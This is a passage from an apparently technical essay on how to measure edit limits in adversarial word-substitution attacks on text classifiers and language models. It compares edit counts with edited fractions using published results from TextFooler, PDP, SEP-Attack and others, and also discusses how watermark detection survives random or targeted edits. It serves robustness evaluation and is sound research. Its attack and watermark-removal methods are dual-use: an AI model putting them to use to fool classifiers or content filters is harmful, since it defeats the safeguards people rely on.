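An attack can run out of queries long before it reaches its edit limit, and text length affects how soon that happens. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of queries that different searches need. Let L be the number of words in the text and T the largest number of candidate replacements for any word. An attack that ranks the words once and then works down the list, as TextFooler does, needs up to roughly L × T queries. A plain greedy search tries every candidate at every position before each replacement, so it needs up to L × T queries per replacement and up to L² × T for a full run.

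They measured both kinds of search on BERT with no query limit. With synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, an attack that ranked words by deletion took an average of 40 queries on MR sentences and 238 on Yelp reviews. The greedy search took 69 on MR and 1,480 on Yelp. A Yelp review is 7.6 times as long as an MR sentence, going by the averages from Jin and colleagues. The ranking attack needed six times as many queries on Yelp as on MR, and the greedy search needed 21 times as many.

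A greedy search limited to k replacements needs up to about k × L × T queries. This number grows in proportion to the length of the text if k is fixed, but it still grows with the square of the length if the limit is a percentage, because k then grows with the text too.

Li and colleagues allowed 50 × L queries for a text of L words, enough to try 50 synonyms once at each position. An average AG News item therefore gets 2,200 queries and an average IMDB review gets 10,400, so longer texts get more search in total but the same amount per word. In practice the limit was loose. Against undefended BERT, TextFooler used an average of 317 queries on AG News and 488 on IMDB. The edit limit would often end a search first, because ranking the 44 words of an average AG News item and then trying 50 synonyms for each of 13 replacements takes about 700 queries, though an attack may also use queries on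 words it leaves unchanged. Models did worse on IMDB, which Li and colleagues attribute to the larger search space in longer texts, but their settings also allowed more edits and more queries there.

A fixed query limit allows fewer queries per word in longer texts. Liang and colleagues allowed 100 queries per text in their main tests, which at their average text lengths is 5.6 queries per word for an MR sentence and 0.75 for a Yelp review. An attack that first ranks words by deleting each one in turn would run out of queries before it finished ranking the words of an average Yelp review, so it would make no edits, whatever the edit limit.

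Some researchers raise the query limit for datasets with longer texts, but not always in proportion to length. Lv and colleagues tested limits from 30 to 750 queries on MR and from 100 to 2,500 on IMDB and Yelp. The highest limits allow 37.5 queries per word for a 20-word MR sentence and 11.6 for a 215-word IMDB review. Yoo and colleagues went up to 3,000 queries on MR, or 150 per word, and 20,000 on Yelp, or about 130 per word. They also found that the best search method depended on the limit: on both datasets, attacks that rank words once did relatively well with few queries, but with more queries, they did worse than greedy search and beam search, a greedy search that keeps several versions of the text at each step.

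PivotAttack, the 2026 attack by Liang and colleagues, makes the edit limit depend on the queries that remain. It first looks for a small set of words that hold the model's prediction in place, then replaces those words. It skips any candidate whose edited fraction exceeds

h = min(h_max, h_base + B/L)

where B is the number of queries left, h_base is a base fraction and h_max is a ceiling. Multiplying by L turns this into a number of words:

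maximum edits = min(h_max × L, h_base × L + B)

The attack may change the base percentage of the text plus one word for every query it has left, up to the ceiling. Liang and colleagues set the base at 10% but don't state the ceiling. If it were 30%, an 18-word MR sentence would have a ceiling of 5.4 edits, and the limit would start to fall only when fewer than four queries remained. For a 133-word Yelp review, the ceiling would be 39.9 edits, and the limit would start to fall at 26 remaining queries. The attack may use up to 80 of its 100 queries to find the important words, so it could have only 20 left when it begins replacing words in the review. The limit would then be 33 edits, or 25% of the text, and would fall with each further query. Two reviews of the same length can therefore have different limits, depending on how many queries the search has used.

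When Liang and colleagues replaced this adaptive limit with a fixed 10% limit, the success rate against one classifier fell from 50.6% to 47.2% on MR and from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp. The adaptive limit never drops below 10%, so its higher success rate may come simply from allowing more edits. A test with the limit fixed at h_max would help to show whether the adaptation itself has any effect.

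## What short and long texts do to each measure

A classifier for long texts can look fragile under a percentage limit and robust under a limit on the number of edits. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran both kinds of test on separate BERT classifiers for the IMDB, MR and SNLI datasets. IMDB, which has the longest texts, was the easiest to attack under the percentage limit and the hardest under the limit on the number of edits.

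### The same classifiers under two limits

For the percentage test, Yang and colleagues attacked all 956 MR test sentences that BERT classified correctly, plus random samples of 1,000 correctly classified texts from IMDB and 1,000 from SNLI. In the SNLI texts, they changed only the hypothesis. Each word had up to five possible replacements. Their attack, pseudo-dynamic programming (PDP), resembles TextFooler but carries forward a shortlist of altered texts instead of one. Before each step, it also checks which remaining position could lower the correct label's score most. An attack counted as a success only if it changed fewer than 25% of the words.

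The count test covered every combination of replacements in 200 sampled texts per dataset, allowing one edit, then two, three and four. If no combination changes the label, no attack can succeed with those replacements and that many edits.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Success rate under the 25% limit | Unbreakable at 1 edit | At 2 edits | At 3 edits | At 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
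| IMDB | 215 | 89.9% | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | not run |
| SNLI | 8 | 84.5% | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| MR | 20 | 65.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |

IMDB has the highest attack success rate under the percentage limit, but also the highest share of unbreakable texts at one, two and three edits. The results reversed in the same way on a BiLSTM, an older type of network. PDP broke 98.9% of IMDB texts, 76.4% of SNLI texts and 74.4% of MR texts under the 25% limit, but with three edits, 54.5% of IMDB texts were unbreakable, compared with 28.0% of MR texts and 17.5% of SNLI texts.

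The count test used fairly small samples. With 200 texts per dataset, the 7-point gap between IMDB and MR at one edit is only about two standard errors, so it could be partly luck. The 18-point gap at three edits is nearly four standard errors. (The IMDB and SNLI percentages aren't multiples of 0.5%, so those samples can't have been exactly 200 texts.)

Converting the 25% limit into edits explains the reversal. In a 20-word MR sentence, "under 25%" allows four edits. Exhaustive search broke 67.5% of MR sentences with four edits, close to PDP's 65.0%. An 8-word SNLI hypothesis allows one edit, and a slightly longer one allows two. Exhaustive search broke 71.4% of hypotheses with one edit and 88.0% with two, and PDP's 84.5% falls between them. An average IMDB review allows 53 edits, so switching from 25% to three edits removes 50 of them, compared with one for the average MR sentence.

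The datasets also rank in opposite orders by the percentage of words actually changed and by the number. PDP's successful attacks changed an average of 2.9% of the words on IMDB, 11.8% on MR and 15.1% on SNLI. That is 4.5 words on IMDB, according to Yang and colleagues, and roughly 2.4 on MR and 1.2 on SNLI. The MR and SNLI counts are rough estimates that multiply the average percentage by the average text length. The same method would give 6.2 words for IMDB instead of the reported 4.5.

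### More positions, but also more evidence

A longer text gives an attack more places to make a change. If each of L words has v possible replacements, the number of texts exactly k edits away from the original is

C(L, k) × v^k

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of L. Yang and colleagues use the same expression as an upper bound on the number of texts within k edits, by counting the original word as one of the v options. The table below gives the number of texts at exactly each distance, with five replacements per word.

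| Edits | 8-word text | 20-word text | 215-word text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 1,075 |
| 2 | 700 | 4,750 | 575,125 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 142,500 | 204 million |
| 4 | 43,750 | 3.0 million | 54 billion |
| Most allowed under 25% | 40 (1 edit) | 3.0 million (4 edits) | about 10^88 (53 edits) |

Real texts have fewer candidates because some words have no suitable synonym, but the growth in their number still explains why Yang and colleagues stopped at three edits on IMDB. Proving that a review was unbreakable at three edits took an average of 6,448 seconds, or about an hour and 47 minutes. The same proof took 21 seconds for an MR sentence and 0.07 seconds for an SNLI hypothesis.

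IMDB reviews have the most candidates under either limit, but how easy a dataset is to attack doesn't depend only on the number of candidates. At three edits, an average IMDB review has about 1,400 times as many candidates as an average MR sentence, yet exhaustive search broke only 38.5% of IMDB reviews, compared with 56.5% of MR sentences.

The likely reason is that long texts repeat their evidence. A reviewer who calls a film dull in the first paragraph may call it a waste of money in the last, so replacing "dull" leaves other signs that the review is negative. In a one-sentence review, a single adjective may be the only sign. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but work on other kinds of model fits it. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compared a language model's outputs before and after a change to its input, and found that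 the effect was harder to detect in longer contexts. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) describes an attack on speech recognition. On a test set where the recogniser normally works well, the attack succeeded on 91.2% of utterances of 6 to 15 words and 74.9% of longer ones. The paper's explanation is that the recogniser can use the extra context to recover.

Extra candidates help an attack only if it can search them. Liu and colleagues attacked BERT on four datasets with TextFooler and their own SEP-Attack, and the two attacks showed opposite trends from the shortest texts to the longest.

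| Attack | Queries allowed | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 100 | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

With 100 queries, TextFooler can't finish ranking the words of an average Yelp or IMDB review. SEP-Attack does most of its search on other models and queries the target only at the end. It can change up to 15% of the text, so it benefits from longer texts, with about 3 edits allowed in an MR sentence and 32 in an IMDB review. The query limit made long reviews look robust to TextFooler, but SEP-Attack found adversarial versions of nearly all of them.

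A similar problem may explain why TextFooler and four other attacks failed on inputs of more than 1,000 words in *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers.

SEP-Attack also did better on long texts against language models, all of them small or old by 2026 standards. Its success rate was 38.7% on AG News and 65.0% on Yelp against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 32.3% and 64.4% against GPT-3.5. Since 15% is about 6 words of an average AG News item and 22 of an average Yelp review, these results don't show that the models would be weaker on Yelp if each text received the same number of edits.

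### What one edit means in a short text

The smallest possible edited fraction for a text of L words is 1/L, or 12.5% for an 8-word sentence. This causes a rounding problem under a low percentage limit. It also means that the edited fraction for a short sentence can look large even when the model is so fragile that editing one word changes its prediction.

This minimum also makes attacks harder to tell apart on short texts, because one edit is often enough and a better search can do little to reduce the count. On SNLI, Yang and colleagues found that successful attacks changed an average of 15.1% of the words with PDP, 15.8% with TextFooler and 16.1% with SemPSO, which searches with a swarm of candidate texts. All three are close to the 12.5% minimum for an average sentence. On the longer IMDB texts, the figures were 2.9%, 8.5% and 4.3%. PDP used fewer edits than both of the others on 498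 of the 1,000 IMDB texts, but on only 30 of the 1,000 SNLI texts.

Short sentences can therefore be hard to attack under a percentage limit but easy to attack under a limit on the number of edits. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* reports a 70% success rate on SNLI, lower than on IMDB, and attributes this to the short hypotheses. Its limit allowed two edits in an average hypothesis. In an exhaustive search by Yang and colleagues, two edits were enough to attack 88% of hypotheses successfully, although they used a different model and different synonyms.

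*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports how often existing attacks on BERT succeed by changing one word. The "one word" columns below give the share of successful attacks, not of all texts, that changed only one word.

| Attack | AG News: success rate | AG News: one word | MR: success rate | MR: one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
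| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

Multiplying the two columns for each dataset gives the share of all attacked texts for which one change was enough for the attack to succeed. For TextFooler, this share is 11% on AG News and 36% on MR, so AG News is much harder to attack by this measure.

Length only weakly explains the gap. Xu and colleagues give an average length of 43 words for AG News and 32 for MR (Jin and colleagues report 20 for MR). A one-third increase in length seems unlikely to cut the one-word share from 49% to 17% by itself.

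An attack may change several words when fewer would have worked. Xu and colleagues built SP-Attack, which finds 50 words that flip the label of many different texts and tries them at every position. By changing only one word, it succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of MR texts. SP-Attack doesn't have to use synonyms, so the comparison with TextFooler isn't entirely fair, but it shows that changing one word can flip the labels of far more texts than TextFooler's one-word successes suggest.

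They also tried every word in BERT's vocabulary at every position in each text, without checking whether the meaning survived. A word flipped the label in at least one position for 9.1% of text-word pairs on AG News and 16.2% on MR. AG News texts have more positions to try, yet the rate was lower, so some other difference between the datasets must matter more.

### TextFooler's results on five datasets

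Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on a wider range of text lengths, and their results show that length alone is a poor predictor of either measure. The table lists their BERT results from the dataset with the shortest texts to the one with the longest. The success rates are calculated from accuracy before and after the attack. The word counts are approximate because they are average lengths multiplied by average percentages.

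| Dataset | Average length (words) | Attack success rate | Share of words changed | Words changed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 87% | 16.7% | 3 |
| AG News | 43 | 87% | 22.0% | 9 |
| Yelp | 152 | 93% | 13.9% | 21 |
| IMDB | 215 | 85% | 6.1% | 13 |
| Fake News | 885 | 80% | 11.7% | 104 |

IMDB needed the smallest change by percentage and AG News the largest. MR needed the fewest words changed and Fake News the most. IMDB took about four times as many edits as MR, but they made up a much smaller share of the text, the same reversal as in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

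The other datasets don't fit a simple rule. AG News items are about twice as long as MR sentences but took nearly three times as many edits, so they look more robust by both measures. Yelp and IMDB pose the same task, yet the shorter Yelp reviews took more edits. Perhaps Yelp reviewers use more words that clearly signal their opinion, or the Yelp classifier learned to use more of the text.

Newer attacks give a similarly mixed picture. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, attacked three types of classifier on five datasets. On the longest texts, news articles averaging 314 words, successful attacks changed an average of 4.8% of the words. (Their discussion gives the length as 1,972 words, but their dataset statistics show that this is the number of characters.)

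Fazla and colleagues interpret the low percentage as a sign that edits must be more concentrated in longer documents, but it may be low mostly because each changed word is a smaller share of a longer text. One-word changes were the most common kind of success, at about 36% of the 6,503 successes by their counts, and one word is 0.3% of a 314-word article but 4.5% of a 22-word passage. Length doesn't explain all the differences. Fact-checking texts averaged 47 words and also had a low average percentage, while Twitter threads averaged 146 words and had a higher one.

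### A simple model of length

A toy classifier helps to explain why the two measures so often disagree. Suppose it gives every word a score, adds the scores together and answers "positive" if the total, S, is above zero. If every replacement lowers the total by the same amount, d, the attack needs

k = S / d

edits, rounded up to a whole number, to bring the total down to zero or less. How k changes with length then depends on how S changes with length. In the examples below, d is 0.5 and a 20-word text has a total score of 2.

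| How the total score grows | Edits for 20 words | Edits for 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't: a few words settle the answer | 4 (20%) | 4 (2%) |
| With the square root of length: many word scores cancel out | 4 (20%) | 13 (6.5%) |
| In proportion to length: each passage adds as much evidence as the last | 4 (20%) | 40 (20%) |

All three cases follow one scaling rule, apart from rounding:

k = c × L^α, and therefore ρ = c × L^(α − 1)

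Here c is a constant, and α (alpha) describes how quickly the required number of edits grows with length. If α = 0, the edit count doesn't depend on length, so it compares short and long texts fairly. If α = 1, the same is true of the edited fraction. In the square-root case, α = 0.5 and both measures depend on length. For any α between 0 and 1, longer texts need more edits but a smaller edited fraction, so they look more robust by count and less robust by percentage, even when the classifier treats every word the same way.

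The model can also show why extra positions help an attack. Suppose the total score is always 2 and one word in ten is sensitive. Replacing a sensitive word lowers the total by 1, while replacing any other word lowers it by 0.2. A 20-word text has two sensitive words, so two edits are enough. A 10-word text has only one, so the attack needs six edits, five of them to ordinary words. The longer text is easier to attack by either measure, and α is negative.

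This is only an illustration, because BERT doesn't add up independent word scores and real attacks often make more edits than necessary. The exponent α can therefore depend on the attack as well as the classifier. The average percentages and lengths that Yang and colleagues report for MR and IMDB give an α of about 0.4 for PDP and 0.8 for TextFooler, which seems to make more unnecessary edits on long texts. The same calculation on Jin and colleagues' TextFooler results gives about 1.4 between MR and AG News and −1.4 between Yelp and IMDB. These values vary too much to justify correcting published results with a single α from the literature.

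### Separating length from task

The datasets differ in task as well as length, which weakens comparisons between them. In some of the one-edit "failures" on SNLI, the model may have been right to change its label, as it was in the swap of "kid" for "girl". Replacing one word usually doesn't change whether a film review is positive or negative. Classifiers also learn from different training texts for each dataset, and one task may depend on fewer words than another.

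A better test would compare short and long texts from the same dataset, using the same classifier, attack and list of synonyms. For a defence, Huang and colleagues divide each dataset into five groups by text length and report results for each group. For an attack, researchers could record the smallest successful edit they find for each text and plot its size against the text's length. α is near 0 if the number of edits stays constant as length increases, and near 1 if the fraction of the text changed stays constant. The search would need enough queries for the longest texts, or the query limit would distort the result.

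*TextBugger* (2018) introduced an attack that misspells words as well as replacing them, and included an early test of the effect of length, using sentiment texts of up to 200 words on three commercial services. Length had little effect on the success rate. The number of words changed rose with length for IBM and Microsoft but stayed nearly constant for Google, so α was apparently close to 0 for Google and higher for the other two. Even for a single task and attack, the better measure for comparing texts of different lengths may depend on the model.

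*DiffuseDef* (2024) tests TextFooler on IMDB reviews grouped by token count. Most models failed more often on longer reviews, and two adversarially trained models resisted almost no attacks on reviews of more than 300 tokens. A defence called RSMI instead did better as reviews grew longer. These results are success rates, so they don't show whether attacks on long reviews had to change more words or a larger share of the text.

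Long and short texts can differ in content even within one dataset. For example, people who write long reviews may have more mixed opinions, which would leave the classifier closer to changing its answer. Lengthening the same input with irrelevant text avoids this problem, and recent work on language models has done so with random noise instead of an adversarial search.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, added irrelevant background text of three different lengths to school maths problems. They inserted one invisible character after every visible character, which kept the rate of noise constant as the texts grew. The table shows the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B with its reasoning mode off.

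| Input | No added text | Short addition | Medium addition | Long addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| With noise | 43.4% | 37.0% | 28.9% | 5.2% |

The extra text alone did almost no harm, but at the same noise rate, the model did far worse on longer inputs. With reasoning mode on, accuracy on noisy inputs fell from 57.5% to 22.3% when the text was added, so a constant fraction was not a length-neutral measure here. The result may not carry over to film reviews, because the added text contained more noise but no further evidence for the answer, whereas a longer review usually contains both.

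*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) also separates the effect of length from the effect of altering words. On the same type of maths problem, adding filler lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.0%, while two kinds of typing error at the same severity setting of 0.1 lowered it to 70.6% and 56.9%. Researchers could estimate α for a language model directly by running a word-replacement attack on texts with different amounts of filler and recording how many edits each text needs.

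## Choosing the unit that fits the question

Edit limits are proxies for things that are harder to measure, such as whether people will notice the change, whether they will still take the same meaning from the text, and what resources the attack requires. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives a practical reason for using such proxies: having people check adversarial texts is inefficient and expensive. Edit counts and edited fractions are good proxies for different things.

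### The argument for each unit

The argument for measuring the share of the text changed is that dense changes are easier to notice and alter more of the meaning. Two odd words in a 200-word review may pass as carelessness, but in a six-word sentence they make up a third of the text.

One reason to count edits is that a single edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence of any length. Replacing "clean" with "dirty" in "The kitchen was clean" changes 25% of the words. In "The kitchen was clean when we arrived on Friday night", the same replacement changes only 10% of the words but reverses the meaning just as completely.

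This argument is weaker for a whole review, which usually makes its point more than once. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) uses sentences taken from IMDB reviews because they contain words strongly associated with one label. In a manual check of 500, 96.8% had the same label as the full review, so reversing one such sentence would often leave others with the original sentiment. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), researchers removed the longest 20% of IMDB reviews to keep the editing manageable, then paid workers to rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment. The number of edits therefore seems a better guide to whether a single statement has changed, while the share of the text changed may be a better guide to the verdict of a long text.

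Whether people notice the edits depends on how they read. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of spotting each replaced word, independently of the others. The chance of spotting at least one of k replacements is

1 − 0.9^k

A 10% limit allows two edits in a 20-word text and 20 in a 200-word text. If a reader has an independent 10% chance of noticing each edit, the chance of noticing at least one is 19% for the short text and 88% for the long one. For someone who reads every word, only the number of edits matters. Someone who skims just 20 words of each text will see about two edits in either, if the edits are evenly spread, so the share of words changed matters for that reader.

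### What 378 readers noticed

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested how edit size affects human readers. They ran nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, MR and Yelp, using only texts of at most 50 words. They grouped the successful adversarial texts by the percentage of words changed, in bins five percentage points wide up to 40%, and drew up to 50 texts for each attack and bin.

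Each of the 378 participants first saw five original texts mixed with five altered ones. They labelled each text as positive or negative, rated its clarity and said whether a computer had altered it. If they thought one had, they marked the suspect words. They then saw four more altered texts, this time knowing how many words had changed, and finally compared those four with the originals.

| Measure | Original texts | Altered texts |
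|---|---|---|
| Readers chose the correct label | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Readers suspected a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

In this experiment, larger changes made readers more suspicious, made the text less clear and preserved less of the original meaning. But the size of the change had no significant correlation with the share of changed words readers could identify, or with whether they chose the correct label, so it did not indicate whether a text had kept its label.

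Heavy editing may still be easier to notice, despite the result for identified words. Readers found 45% of the changed words when they didn't know how many there were and 52% when they did. If they find about half at any edit size, they find one changed word when there are two and five when there are ten.

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the size of a change as the number of modified words, but they bin changes by the fraction of words modified. A 40% change is four edits in a 10-word text and 20 in a 50-word text. If the lowest bin covers changes of up to 5%, it can't contain any text shorter than 20 words, because one edit would change more than 5% of the words. The average text length may therefore differ between bins.

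The mix of attacks also differs between bins. Two of the nine, FGA and IGA, never change more than 20% of the words, and FGA's texts aroused the least suspicion. FGA's absence from the higher bins could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of size. Because the study capped text length, it also did not test whether 20 edits in 200 words look as odd as two in 20, which is the main disagreement between the units. Dyrmishi and colleagues acknowledge that people may perceive changes differently in longer texts.

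### Which words change

The choice of attack made a large difference to whether readers chose the correct label, as these four examples from the same experiment show.

| Attack | Readers chose the correct label | Readers suspected alteration | Average clarity (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 |

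Readers found BAE's texts less suspicious than TextFooler's, but they labelled them correctly only slightly more often than chance. BAE gets its replacements from a language model that predicts which words fit the gap, and an opposite can fit as well as a synonym. "The acting was dull" is as fluent as "The acting was superb". Neither the edit count nor the edited fraction distinguishes a replacement that reverses the meaning from one that preserves it.

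Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024) argue in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that suspicion comes in degrees. They give two altered versions of a film-review sentence. In one, "graced" has become "gaced", which a reader could take for a typo. In the other, TextFooler has changed five of the 17 words, turning "american teen comedies" into "usa childish comedies".

Raters scored film-review sentences from 1 (certainly written by a human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). The average score was 2.05 for unaltered sentences, 2.24 for TextFooler's, 2.55 for those from an attack that makes typing errors, and 2.68 for BAE's. So on average, raters found typing errors more suspicious than TextFooler's synonyms, contrary to the opening example. The typing-error attack also kept slightly more of the original words, by a standard measure of word overlap.

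Across all the sentences, the correlation between that overlap and suspicion was −0.064, so overlap accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in the ratings. Tonni and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 315 sentences, and all three agreed on only 43, so noise in the ratings may explain some of the weakness. Still, a measure of how much text had changed barely helped predict which sentences people would distrust.

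Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) later studied particular kinds of odd replacement in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*. They showed raters 1,800 customer reviews next to TextFooler's versions, with the changed words highlighted. The raters scored each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average was 2.82 overall and 3.12 where TextFooler had changed a name, for instance by turning "china", the country, into "porcelain". Wrong word forms and foreign words had no significant effect, though only 22 reviews contained foreign words. All three types together explained about 0.4% of the variation in scores, so banning them can't be a complete answer.

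Tonni and colleagues then blocked all three types of replacement and attacked the 449 reviews with the worst scores again. New raters gave better scores to 247 of them. The block probably didn't cause all of that improvement, because many of the original scores came from a single rater, and reviews chosen for unusually bad scores tend to score better when rated again. Rerating the unchanged versions too would have shown how much of the improvement came from rerating alone.

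There is less evidence on long texts. In a study of attacks on automated peer review, Lin and colleagues showed 31 master's and PhD students an attacked paper next to a clean one and asked them to pick out the attacked one. The students also looked for the altered paragraph in a paper they knew had been attacked.

| Attack | Modification rate (characters, edited sentences only) | Picked the attacked paper | Found the altered paragraph |
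|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | 0.7% | 88% | 69% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.9% | 62% | 96% |
| TextFooler | 7.6% | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | 13.6% | 50% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | 131% | 73% | 21% |

Stray punctuation changed the fewest characters but was the easiest attack to recognise in a side-by-side comparison. BERT-Attack's word replacements changed far more, yet students did no better than chance at recognising them. The figures are rough because students could also answer that they couldn't tell, and 72% did so for BERT-Attack. The modification rates also ignore unedited sentences, so the results can't show whether a count or a whole-paper fraction would predict detection better. They do show that the type of edit can matter more than the number of characters it changes. Token fractions have the same weakness. Li and colleagues note that look-alike letters and zero-width spaces change many tokens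 even when the text looks similar.

Whether readers' suspicions matter depends on the attack. A fake review or a phishing email has to get past a filter and then convince a person, so it fails if it looks machine-made. Someone trying to get an insult past a content filter may not care how odd it looks, as long as the target understands it.

### What an edit costs the attacker

The other argument for the count is that each edit uses some of the attacker's resources. Researchers have developed this idea furthest for tabular data, which are records with a fixed set of fields, such as bank transactions. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that attacks on such data should be limited by what the attacker can afford, not by how similar the altered record looks. In their example, a fraud detector sees the amount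 of a payment and the device that sent it. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone costs the attacker money, but it makes little sense to ask whether the switch is imperceptible.

If changing field i costs c_i, a simple version of the limit is

total of c_i over the changed fields ≤ b

where b is the attacker's budget. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) shows that a limit on the number of changes is a special case of this rule, in which every change costs 1 and a changed field can take any value. A percentage limit on text fits the same formula if each edit costs 1/L and the budget is ρ. An edit to a 200-word text then costs a tenth as much as an edit to a 20-word text, which is hard to justify as a description of anyone's expenses.

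The budget can reasonably vary with what the attacker stands to gain. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost. An attacker who wants at least $50 of profit could spend up to $150 to get a $200 fraud through and up to $1,950 for a $2,000 fraud. A defender who doesn't know the exact costs can use a lower bound on them, because a system that resists an attacker with those costs also resists one with higher costs.

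When every record has the same number of fields, the count and the fraction always give the same ranking, because dividing by a constant doesn't change the order. The reversals between text datasets therefore can't happen here. However, the count doesn't measure how far each value moves. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) note in *CaFA* that limiting the number of changed fields may let an attack alter those few by any amount. Their attack therefore tries to keep both the number of changed fields and the largest change small, after putting the fields on a common scale.

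The cost argument carries over only partly to text. Once an attacker has the software, replacing a 20th word costs almost nothing, though the queries needed to find the replacement may cost more. An edit count measures expense best when someone has to pay for each change or make it by hand.

### A case where the fraction follows from the mechanism

Random damage to a watermark gives a clear reason to use the fraction. Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *TANGO*, describe a watermark for language models that fill in the words of a text in no fixed order. A secret key sorts the vocabulary into three groups, called colours. While writing, the model favours tokens whose colours satisfy a rule linking each token to the one two places before it. In ordinary text, about a third of these pairs satisfy the rule by chance. The detector counts the matches, C, among T pairs and computes

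z = (C − T/3) / (σ√T), with σ² = 1/3 × 2/3

A high z means more matches than chance would produce.

Now suppose that random noise corrupts each token with probability ρ, independently of the others, and gives it a random colour. A pair survives only if both of its tokens do, which has a probability of (1 − ρ)². A damaged pair matches no more often than chance, so it adds nothing to the expected score. Therefore

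expected score after corruption = (1 − ρ)² × expected score before

If each check involved r tokens instead of two, the exponent would be r. Corrupting 30% of the tokens leaves 49% of the expected score with two tokens per check and 17% with five. The formula doesn't include the length of the text, so the fraction of tokens corrupted determines the proportional loss.

An experiment by Arabi and colleagues supports this. After they replaced 30% of the words with synonyms, the detector recognised 96% of watermarked texts when each check used two tokens and 38% when it used five. This isn't an exact test of the formula, because each setting had only 24 texts and the watermark is designed so that synonyms often keep the same colour.

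Length still affects whether detection succeeds, because the expected score of an undamaged text grows with the square root of its length. Suppose the expected score is 6 for a text with 100 pairs and 12 for one with 400, and the detector needs a score of 4. Corrupting 30% of the tokens lowers the expected scores to 2.9 and 5.9, so the detector would usually miss the short text and recognise the long one. A test report should therefore give the text length as well as the fraction of tokens corrupted.

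The formula also holds only if the damage is random. Corrupting half the tokens at random leaves a quarter of the expected score. An attacker who corrupts two tokens, skips two and repeats the pattern also changes half of them, but damages every pair and reduces the expected score to zero. Choosing which words to edit isn't always so effective in practice. In a test by Arabi and colleagues, an attacker who used the secret key to choose which words to regenerate removed the watermark no faster than random editing did.

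### Which unit to use

The table gives a suitable main unit for five common situations. When texts vary in length, reporting the edit count, the edited fraction and the length together lets readers convert between the units.

| Situation | Suitable unit | Reason | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will read the text | Edited fraction in words, with the count beside it | Denser changes made short texts more suspicious and less clear | It doesn't show which words changed, and evidence on long texts is thin |
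| Typing errors | Character edits: a count for deliberate misspellings, a share of all characters for accidental ones | One wrong letter counts as one edit, not as a whole word or several tokens | A tiny change can be conspicuous or reverse a word's meaning |
| A fixed number of editable fields | Number of fields changed, weighted by cost if the costs are known | Each change takes effort or money, and every record has the same number of fields | It ignores how far each value moves |
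| Random noise | Fraction of tokens or characters corrupted | Each one has the same chance of damage | It can understate the harm from an attacker who chooses where to edit |
| Worst-case guarantees | Edit count, with the permitted kinds of edit stated | The guarantee has to cover the most damaging choice of that many edits | It treats a harmless synonym and a reversed meaning as equal |

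## Averaging edit sizes over a test set

Yang and colleagues note that anyone who knows a text's length can easily convert between its edit count and its edited fraction. But papers mostly report averages over a whole test set, and an average edit count can't be converted into an average edited fraction, or the reverse.

Suppose an attack changes three words in a 10-word text and six in a 200-word text.

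| | 10-word text | 200-word text | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit count | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Text length (words) | 10 | 200 | 105 |
| Edited fraction | 30% | 3% | 16.5% |

Multiplying the mean fraction by the mean length gives 17.3 words, which is almost four times the true mean of 4.5 and far more than the attack changed in either text. Dividing the total edits by the total words (9 by 210) gives a pooled fraction of 4.3%, about a quarter of the mean fraction.

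Both percentages are correct. The mean fraction gives every text equal weight, while the pooled fraction weights each text by its number of words, so the 200-word text counts 20 times as much as the 10-word one. The statistician Udny Yule drew this distinction in 1934 while comparing death rates, as *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) recounts. He called the two kinds of figure an "average of ratios" and a "ratio of averages".

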